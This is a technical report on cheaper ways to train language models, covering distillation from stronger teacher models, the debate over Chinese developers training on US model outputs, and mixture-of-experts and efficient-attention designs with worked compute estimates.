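After ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and announced that they had nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on a programming test, a test of factual questions and MMLU, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style without its knowledge, and raters often missed the errors.

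Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating commercial models.

A narrower experiment in the same study worked. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions with answers, in the style of one of the tests, and a student trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Imitating all of ChatGPT's skills in 2023, rather than one, would have taken a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus. Most later successes have also been narrow, with developers training base models much stronger than those of 2023 to reason step by step in mathematics, code and science.

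### A thousand examples or a million

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted text left 51,581. They then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. To choose the final 1,000, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning.

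Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $20. The table compares the result with models of the same size trained on more examples:

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

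The first thousand examples raised the AIME score by 23 points, and the next 799,000 raised it by about as much again. The comparison is rough because the projects used different teachers. The s1 team also raised its model's scores to 56.7 on AIME and 59.6 on GPQA without more training, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. This often led the model to recheck its work.

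Training on the full 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and gave nearly the same scores as training on the selected thousand. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment can't show that the other 58,000 examples were useless. The evidence that selection matters is somewhat better. Training on a random thousand gave a score of 36.7% on AIME, and training on a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the model scored before this training.

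Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples suffice because the model had already seen much reasoning in pretraining, and fine-tuning only activates that ability. This would also explain much of the change since 2023, when base models had less reasoning ability for fine-tuning to activate. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, but from the same s1 model, so it adds no independent evidence.

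Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, studied larger datasets in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each one they changed a single step of the procedure, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. Some of their results:

| Choice | Option and average score | Alternative and average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of code questions | Best two, 41.3 | Best sixteen, 36.4 |
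| Selecting mathematics answers | At random, 41.6 | Checked by a GPT model, 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B, 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1, 41.6 |
| Teacher for code | QwQ-32B, 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1, 42.3 |

Adding weaker question sources for variety hurt performance. Choosing harder questions, or those that drew longer answers from a model, worked better than selecting questions with the fastText classifiers common in pretraining. Collecting more answers per question helped about as much as adding more questions. The final dataset has 16 answers per question, so its 1.2 million examples need only about 75,000 questions.

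Surprisingly, none of the methods for filtering answers clearly beat keeping everything, and a grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 dataset to be correct. A wrong solution may still contain many sound steps, and a teacher fails most often on hard questions, so removing its failures also makes the dataset easier. However, Xie and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning after they removed wrong answers and adjusted the training settings. Checks that a program can run at almost no cost are a sensible precaution, but using a second model to grade answers is worth paying for only if a trial shows a benefit.

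### What the student keeps

The largest gains are on tests that resemble the training questions. The final OpenThoughts model, OpenThinker3-7B, compares with its starting point as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 2.0 | 42.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (programming) | 16.3 | 51.7 |
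| GPQA (science) | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (expert questions in many fields) | 12.7 | 10.2 |

Guha and colleagues did not use HMMT, this version of LiveCodeBench or Humanity's Last Exam when choosing their recipe. The model's new skill therefore carried over to unfamiliar problems in mathematics and programming, but not to the broad range of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where scores this low may mostly reflect guessing.

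They also report a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA over DeepSeek's student of the same size. That student scored 33.2 in their own test, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points.

DeepSeek's students show how the result depends on size. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of them were reasoning problems and the rest covered other tasks such as writing, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The Qwen students scored as follows:

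| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 37 billion active parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

On MATH, the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gets 86% of the teacher's score. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The 32-billion-parameter student's margin above that is 80% of the teacher's, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student's is 19%.

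A likely reason is that a student model can reuse reasoning habits, such as checking intermediate results, on every problem, but can't reuse facts in the same way. Competition problems state most of what the solver needs, while GPQA questions assume specialist knowledge. A model has to learn that knowledge fact by fact, a small model can store less of it, and a few thousand worked solutions cover very little of it.

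This is also why estimates of the compute saved vary so much with the test. Epoch AI notes that developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks, and that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling knowledge. The loss can be hard to notice in ordinary use, since human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Small models improved much more from training on a stronger model's text than from reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base with only reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, while the one trained on R1's text scored 72.6 and 62.1. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens. Training a model of this size on them once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $1,600.

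### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, was the best teacher in the OpenThoughts experiments, even though DeepSeek-R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on an exam for engineering applicants. Student models trained on QwQ's answers to mathematics questions averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 for those trained on R1's answers. Training on code answers from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, lowered the student model's average score on programming tests from about 17 to 0.5.

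The experiments don't show why. QwQ and the student both come from the Qwen family, so QwQ's text may be closer to what the student already writes, and the student may need to change less to imitate it. That would fit the finding that on-policy distillation fails when teacher and student reason too differently. A very strong teacher may also skip steps that a weaker student needs. And since the student copies everything, it also picks up any unusual formatting or rambling in the teacher's text.

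Lambert reports that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. Stronger teachers do sometimes help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the s1 team later got a better model by replacing Gemini's reasoning with R1's. A benchmark ranking is therefore a poor way to choose a teacher. A team does better to have two or three candidates answer the same questions, train a copy of its student on each set of answers, and compare the results.

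### How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from US models

Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the US frontier developers with far less compute. Some of them have trained on text from US models, and observers disagree about how much this has helped them keep up. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. Epoch AI inferred in April 2026, with little confidence, that learning from stronger models could reduce the compute needed several-fold. Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, think distillation mainly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning,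 which produces most of the later gains. Lambert adds that distillation contributes a smaller share of the result as developers do more reinforcement learning.

The officials base their case partly on the volume of use. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), by the US policy institute SCSP, lists the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to each company: at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. SCSP calls these allegations that nobody has independently verified.

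Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert accepts that so much text could meaningfully improve post-training, but considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

However, the number of examples is a poor guide to how much they improve a model. The s1 model gained 23 points on AIME from a thousand examples, so even 150,000 could matter to a developer entering a new field. A developer such as DeepSeek, which already has strong reasoning models, might gain little from millions more.

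Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 to produce material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that training on stronger models' output is common in Chinese industry as well as in universities. They don't measure how much it improved the models, and two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

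The timing doesn't settle the matter either. SCSP's chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, and shows the gap between the best US and Chinese models falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The largest reported set of exchanges, Alibaba's, dates from April to June 2026, long after the gap had narrowed. Earlier use may have gone unreported, though, and the US agencies date the practice back to at least late 2024. SCSP warns that the convergence doesn't establish a cause.

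Millidge's best evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from a teacher. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. The base model could have been trained on web text written by other reasoning models, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model released before o1, the first reasoning model. That model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own fine-tuned version, which shows that a model can learn to reason without a teacher.

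But R1-Zero is a very large model. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on a teacher's output scored 26 points higher on AIME than the one trained with a long reinforcement-learning run. Millidge's argument is therefore convincing for large developers but much weaker for small ones. DeepSeek's teacher model was also Chinese, so a developer can depend heavily on a teacher without depending on an American one.

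Everyone in this dispute has some stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, US officials are defending restrictions on China, and Millidge acknowledges that Zyphra also prefers distilling from models to paying human experts because it is much cheaper. Lambert's judgement draws on experience building open models, but neither Lambert nor Millidge measures how much each source contributed to a model's gains.

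A controlled experiment could settle much of this. A developer would make three copies of one base model pretrained on text from before ChatGPT. One copy would start post-training on its own answers that passed a check, one on an open-weight model's answers, and one on a US frontier model's answers, with that company's permission. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning, with regular tests in many fields. If their scores converged, the teachers' answers would have given only a head start. If the copy trained on the frontier model's answers stayed ahead of the one trained on the open-weight model's answers, the difference would show what Chinese developers stand to lose without access to US models.

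The experiment should also count all the compute, including pretraining. Suppose the copy without a teacher needs 10²² FLOP of post-training to reach a certain score, and a copy with one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, including the compute used to write the teacher's answers. Post-training compute falls fourfold, but if pretraining took 3 × 10²² FLOP, the project's total compute falls only 1.2-fold. To reduce the total several-fold, the teacher's text would also have to make up for a smaller or less thoroughly trained base model.

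Tighter access to US models may provide a rougher test. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios predicts abilities acquired this way may not hold up as detection improves. Millidge expects losing access would not slow Chinese developers much, since they could pay domestic experts for examples or learn from their own models' successful attempts.

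### What the terms of use allow

Distillation is not illegal in itself. The agencies behind the September advisory recognize it as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. For most small teams, the main restriction is the contract they accept to use a closed model. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. A team should therefore get permission before fine-tuning a general-purpose assistant on GPT's or Claude's answers.

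Lambert writes that academics and open-model builders in the US worried a great deal about such terms in 2022 and 2023, but that no company had taken action against a smaller builder by early 2026. The terms are still in the contract, though, and a start-up may have to explain to customers or investors where its training data came from.

Open-weight models are a safer source of training text. A team can run one on its own hardware and read its reasoning in full, and permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't restrict what it does with the output. Some other open-weight licences set conditions, so the team should check the licence for the exact version it uses. Closed models have also become less useful as teachers. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning, which made the s1 dataset possible, but later hid it. Lambert suspects Google did this because it feared distillation.

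Thinking Machines Lab took the open-weight route with Inkling, a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The company pretrained the model itself, then began fine-tuning with text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, as the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The student went on to match or beat this teacher on many tests, according to the scores in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026):

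| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.0 | 50.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 77.6 | 76.8 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8 | 51.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 43.9 | 36.9 |

A student model can therefore outperform the teacher whose text it was trained on, if it has a strong base model and further training. We can't tell from the comparison how much Kimi's text contributed, because the company didn't publish a version trained without it.

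Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that other prominent US developers now build products on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital objects that US companies are allowed to learn from Chinese models but not from the best American ones. It proposes that frontier developers sell metered training rights to approved companies, perhaps for models somewhat behind their newest.

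Chinese authorities have also discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A team that has already downloaded a teacher model could keep using it, but might not have access to newer ones.

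## Model designs that need less compute per token

A team can design a model to use fewer operations per token by running only part of the network for each token, or by comparing each token with fewer of the tokens before it. How much either change saves depends on how many operations each part of an ordinary model uses.

### Where a transformer spends its operations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

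An attention layer multiplies a token's numbers by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Each earlier token's score is the dot product of its key with the current token's query. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, uses them to average the earlier tokens' values, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the queries, keys and values.

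In the classic design, the four attention matrices have d² parameters each and the feed-forward network has 8d². At two operations per parameter, a forward pass takes 24d² operations per token in each layer. A token in a text of n tokens has about n/2 tokens before it on average, so computing the scores takes nd operations and averaging the values takes another nd. Relative to the rest of the layer, this step costs

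2nd / 24d² = n / 12d.

The table below gives the results for a model with a width of 4,096. The last column shows the share of the total that a design saves if three out of four layers avoid this step, as in several recent models.

| Context length (tokens) | Attention scores, relative to the rest | Saving if three layers in four avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8% | 6% |
| 8,192 | 17% | 11% |
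| 32,768 | 67% | 30% |
| 131,072 | 2.7 times | 55% |
| 1,048,576 | 21 times | 72% |

With short texts, the weight matrices take most of the compute, and two-thirds of their parameters are in the feed-forward networks. A mixture of experts reduces the compute those networks use per token. More efficient attention helps mainly with long texts, but small models benefit from it at shorter lengths, because halving a model's width doubles the ratio of attention compute to weight-matrix compute.

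### How a mixture of experts chooses

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A router, which is a small matrix, gives each expert a score for the token. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Many designs also have a shared expert that processes every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common patterns.

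Without correction, routing tends to become uneven. An expert that gets more tokens early improves faster and then gets even more of them, while others learn little. GPUs that hold underused experts also sit idle. Older designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but this penalty can conflict with the goal of predicting text well. A newer method gives each expert a bias that affects only which experts are selected. After every training step, the program slightly lowers the biases of overused experts and raises those of underused ones.

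Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. Over the last 30 steps, expert B has received too many tokens and expert C too few. Each bias has moved by 0.001 per step, the rate used in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Expert | Score | Bias | Score plus bias | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.62 | not used |
| C | 0.60 | +0.03 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
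| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | not used |

With the biases, the layer uses experts A and C instead of A and B. It calculates their weights from the original scores (0.80/1.40 and 0.60/1.40), so the biases change which experts run but not how the layer weights the chosen ones.

DeepSeek-V4 adds a very small penalty for imbalance within a single text. In its first three expert layers, it assigns experts by a fixed rule based on the token instead of a learned router. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and allocates them directly from the distribution of router scores. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, this removes a sensitive setting that the team would otherwise have to tune.

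### How much it saves over a dense model

The most direct measurements come from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by the Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The team trained more than 300 models to measure the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model, which they call efficiency leverage. They first found good learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data for each design, so that poor tuning would not skew the comparison. They then varied the number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the compute per token fixed. At every budget up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the model with the smallest share of active experts, 0.8%, had the lowest loss.

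The size of the experts mattered too. For a fixed amount of compute, splitting them into more and smaller ones helped until each was about one-sixth as wide as the model, and then began to hurt. At that size, the team's fitted formula is approximately

gain = (A + 0.016)^(1.025 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C),

where A is the share of experts active and C is the training compute. It gives these gains:

| Share of experts active | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
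|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11 |

The right-hand column extrapolates well beyond the experiments, so Tian and colleagues tested the 3.1% row with a larger pair of models. They compared a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, with a dense model of 6.1 billion. Training on the same trillion tokens took 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the mixture and 3.7 × 10²² for the dense model. Their final losses were within about 0.01, a difference that would change the sevenfold saving by about 20% at most, by the conversion used earlier.

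The mixture averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but the gap between them varied widely by benchmark. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the mixture scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. On the programming test HumanEval-Plus, the mixture scored 51.8 and the dense model 35.4. Two models with the same loss can therefore have quite different abilities, so a team should test for the abilities it needs.

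In these experiments the saving grew with compute, whereas Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the advantage fades beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute that earlier result to the fixed amount of training text, because a mixture of experts needs more tokens than a dense model to reach its potential. In their own large comparison, the dense model learned faster at first and the mixture caught up only later, so a trial that stopped early would have understated the saving. In theory, the saving does not necessarily grow with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly lowers the loss curve by a constant factor without making it steeper.

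If the saving grows with the size of the training run, mixtures of experts help frontier developers more than smaller ones. At the 3.1% setting, the gain is 4.6 for a run that costs $200 and 7.2 for one that costs $20,000. Gundlach and colleagues found similar growth for the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers.

Recent large models all have a similar share of their parameters active:

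| Model | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion (3.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) |

*Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), a set of reading notes, reports that Moonshot also found that adding experts at fixed compute kept lowering the loss. Judged by loss alone, even sparser models than these would be better, but developers stop where they do partly because sparse models have drawbacks that a count of operations leaves out.

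### What the operation count leaves out

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its experts. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training the Ling team's model therefore takes 280 GB of memory, while training the dense model it matched takes 98 GB.

A large mixture also has to move data between GPUs, because its experts are spread over many of them and each token's numbers must travel to the chosen experts and back. The calculation in *DeepSeek-V4* shows when this slows training. For a model of width h, sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. An expert with inner width w does 6hw operations on the token, or 2w operations per byte transferred.

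The experts in DeepSeek-V4-Pro have an inner width, w, of 3,072. If all the chosen experts were on other GPUs, a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need to exchange about 65 GB per second. The Ling team's experts have an inner width of 384, so the same GPU would need to exchange 520 GB per second. A 400-gigabit network link between servers carries 50 GB per second. Links between GPUs in the same server are much faster, so small experts work best when they all fit in one server. DeepSeek wrote software that transfers data for one group of experts while computing another, which hides most of the delay, but few small teams could write such software themselves.

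Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, measured how these overheads affect the choice of design. They trained about 150 mixture-of-experts models at Amazon, fitted a scaling law for the loss, and built a program that predicts how fast a design will run on a given set of GPUs. Its predictions were within 15% of measured speeds on average. For the same number of operations, a higher share of inactive parameters always gave a lower loss within the range tested. But on 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per operation as the densest, and the design with the smallest experts took 2.7 times as long as the one with the largest.

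The program then searched for the design with the lowest predicted loss after 20 days of training on 256 GPUs. The best design had 96 experts per layer, used two for each token and had 4.4% of its parameters active. It performed 37% fewer operations than the design that kept the GPUs busiest, but had a lower predicted loss. When Sarkar and colleagues varied the number of GPUs and days, the best share of active parameters stayed between about 4% and 8.5%, close to the shares developers have chosen in practice. The study trained no dense models, so it can't show how much of the saving over dense training remains on real hardware.

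In four larger training runs, one design lost its early lead. Compared at equal numbers of operations, a model with small experts and 5.6 billion active parameters was ahead of one with larger experts and 8.5 billion active parameters for most of the run, but by about 10²² FLOP its lead was smaller than the noise in the curves. The larger-expert model also ran about 1.2 times as fast, so it took the lead much earlier when the two were compared at equal GPU time. A team with a budget of $5,000 that compared operations would have stopped before the lead disappeared and might have chosen the small experts. It would have made a better choice by comparing GPU-hours.

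The best values for other settings also change with scale. Tian and colleagues found that below 10²⁰ FLOP, models did best when a sixth of the active experts were shared, while larger runs did better with a twelfth. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, models did best with no dense layers at the bottom of the network, but at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, making two or three of the 60 layers dense worked better. Both effects were small, so a team can copy a published design without losing much.

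Routing also makes training less stable. DeepSeek's engineers traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily, but two other measures worked. The first was to limit the size of the values inside the experts. The second was to choose experts for a while after a jump using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which adds about 20% to training time while it is active. DeepSeek admits it doesn't fully understand why either works. Arcee also had trouble with routing while training Trinity Large.

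Mixture-of-experts models also need more training text than dense models. According to the Ling team's formulas, the best mixture for 10²² FLOP of training compute uses about 320 billion tokens, and the best dense model uses 180 billion. Mixtures are therefore less suitable for languages with few written sources.

Fine-tuning has a similar problem. If a team fine-tunes a model on 316 million tokens and the model routes each token to 12 of its 384 experts, the average expert receives about 10 million. Experts rarely chosen for the new text receive far fewer, so some parts of the model barely change while others may memorize their examples. Full fine-tuning also needs as much memory per expert as pretraining.

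*LatentMoE* (2026) describes a design that compresses the list of numbers that represents each token into a shorter one before sending it to the experts. The experts then need fewer parameters, and the GPUs exchange less data. This lets developers add more experts and use more of them per token with the same total compute. Kimi K3 uses a version of this design.

### When a team with eight GPUs should stay dense

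The four-week run from the start of this report trains a dense model with 8 billion parameters on eight H100s. By the Ling team's formula, a mixture-of-experts model with an eighth of its experts active should match it with about 3.3 times less compute. That model would have roughly 2.4 billion active parameters and 14 billion in total. Training it would take about 220 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, which fits easily in the server's 640 GB. Eight consumer cards with 24 GB each have only 192 GB, enough for the dense model but not for the mixture-of-experts model.

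The mixture may save less time than compute because its experts perform many small matrix multiplications, which use a GPU less efficiently than a few large ones. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating them as one large multiplication overestimates efficiency by up to a factor of ten. In small models, the CPU may also be too slow to launch so many separate operations, and this problem worsens with more experts on each GPU. If the mixture runs at half the dense model's efficiency, the saving falls from 3.3-fold to about 1.7-fold, and the run takes 17 days instead of the dense model's 28. At a third of the dense model's efficiency, the mixture saves almost no time.

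The published speed tests start at 32 GPUs, so a team with eight has to run its own. An hour of training with each design is enough to compare their speeds. A dense model is the better choice if the mixture doesn't fit in memory or runs so slowly that it loses the predicted saving. A dense model is also better if the finished model has to run on a phone or a single small GPU, because in 16-bit format the mixture takes 28 GB and the dense model takes 16 GB. For a run of a few hundred dollars, the saving is too small to justify the extra engineering. A mixture with moderate sparsity and all its experts in one server is worth trying in the remaining cases, which are mainly pretraining runs of several weeks on GPUs with plenty of memory.

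How a team divides a model among its GPUs can matter as much as the model's design. In the Amazon tests, the best way of dividing a model was up to 3.1 times as fast as the worst way of dividing the same model.

### Cheaper attention

Attention uses memory as well as compute. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a 32-layer model of width 4,096, this cache takes 524 kilobytes per token in 16-bit format, or 69 GB for a text of 131,072 tokens. That is over four times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights in the same format.

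The most common remedy lets several heads share one set of keys and values. If every four heads share a set, the cache shrinks to 17 GB. Another method, multi-head latent attention, stores a short compressed list of numbers for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. These methods do little to reduce the number of score calculations, because every head still compares its own query with every earlier token. Using fewer heads does reduce that number, and Kimi K2 has 64 heads, half as many as DeepSeek-V3's 128.

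Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a layer makes about 64 times fewer comparisons in a 131,072-token text than it would with full attention. Information from further back can still reach a token indirectly, because each layer can carry it forward by up to one window, but details may get lost.

Sparse attention can reach any earlier token but uses only a few. An indexer, a small network that needs little compute, scores the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation uses only those with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V4 also merges neighbouring tokens. About half of its layers combine every four tokens into one entry and, in the Pro model, select up to 1,024 entries. The other layers combine every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries, which number about 8,000 at a million tokens. Both kinds of layer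 also use the last 128 tokens without merging them.

Linear attention removes the growing cache. If a layer uses the raw scores as weights, its output for a query q is the sum of (q · k)v over all earlier keys k and values v. This sum equals q multiplied by a single matrix, the sum of all the products kvᵀ. The model can therefore keep one matrix per head and add to it after each token, without going back to earlier tokens. The compute per token stays the same however long the text is.

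In Kimi K3 this matrix has 128 × 128 entries, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary cache with keys and values of 128 entries each would take up that much space after 64 tokens. A longer text has to fit in the same space, so the model can't recall every detail exactly. Kimi's version adds learned gates that control how quickly different parts of the matrix fade. Developers still keep some layers with access to the individual tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which surveys the designs of recent models, finds that the most common mix is about one such layer in four.

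### What the comparisons found

Moonshot tested such a mix before building K3. Its October 2025 report, *Kimi Linear*, describes a 48-billion-parameter model in which 7 of 27 layers use full attention and the rest use linear attention. In matched comparisons, Moonshot found that the mixed model outperformed one with only full attention on short texts, long texts and in reinforcement learning. These tests are better evidence than a comparison of two finished products, but they come from the company that developed the method.

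K3 uses nearly the same proportions at almost 60 times the size, with 69 linear layers and 24 full ones. That removes about three-quarters of the growing cache. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model converts compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The figure includes the effects of the new attention, sparser experts, better data and a better training recipe, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

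In November 2026, Moonshot switched the 24 full-attention layers to sparse attention in K3.1 Pro. As Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, each of these layers now selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens instead of using them all. The model must still store every token because the layers may select it later, so the change reduces computation but not cache size.

Some of K3's changes increase the compute needed for training. One lets layers draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers, which Raschka says adds about 4% to training compute and lowers the loss slightly. Near the worked example, using 4% more compute without this change would lower the loss by only 0.002, so the change is worthwhile if it lowers the loss by more than that. Most teams can't reliably measure a difference that small.

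DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that the earlier V3.2 needed, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. Part of these savings comes from storing and computing numbers in fewer bits. The smaller V4-Flash base model also beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, scoring 88.7 against 87.8 on MMLU, but it did worse on the programming test BigCodeBench, scoring 56.8 against 63.9. DeepSeek also changed the training data and the optimizer, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the new attention.

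### Savings in training and savings in use

The savings in training, which DeepSeek's percentages don't cover, depend on the length of the training texts, and most pretraining texts are short. At a length of 8,192 tokens, even eliminating the computation of attention scores would save only 14% of training compute, a 1.17-fold gain. The gain from a mixture of experts can be several times larger.

| Change | In training | In use |
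|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Several times fewer operations, but more memory and data exchange | Fewer operations per token, but every expert has to be stored |
| Shared or compressed keys and values | Little change | Much smaller cache |
| Sliding windows and linear attention | Large savings only on long texts | Large savings on long texts and a smaller cache |
| Sparse attention over individual tokens | Large savings only on long texts | Fewer operations on long texts, but the same cache |

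Developers usually limit the compute needed for long texts by introducing them late in training. DeepSeek began with sequences of 4,000 tokens and increased the length in steps to a million. V4-Flash used ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention when the sequences reached 64,000 tokens.

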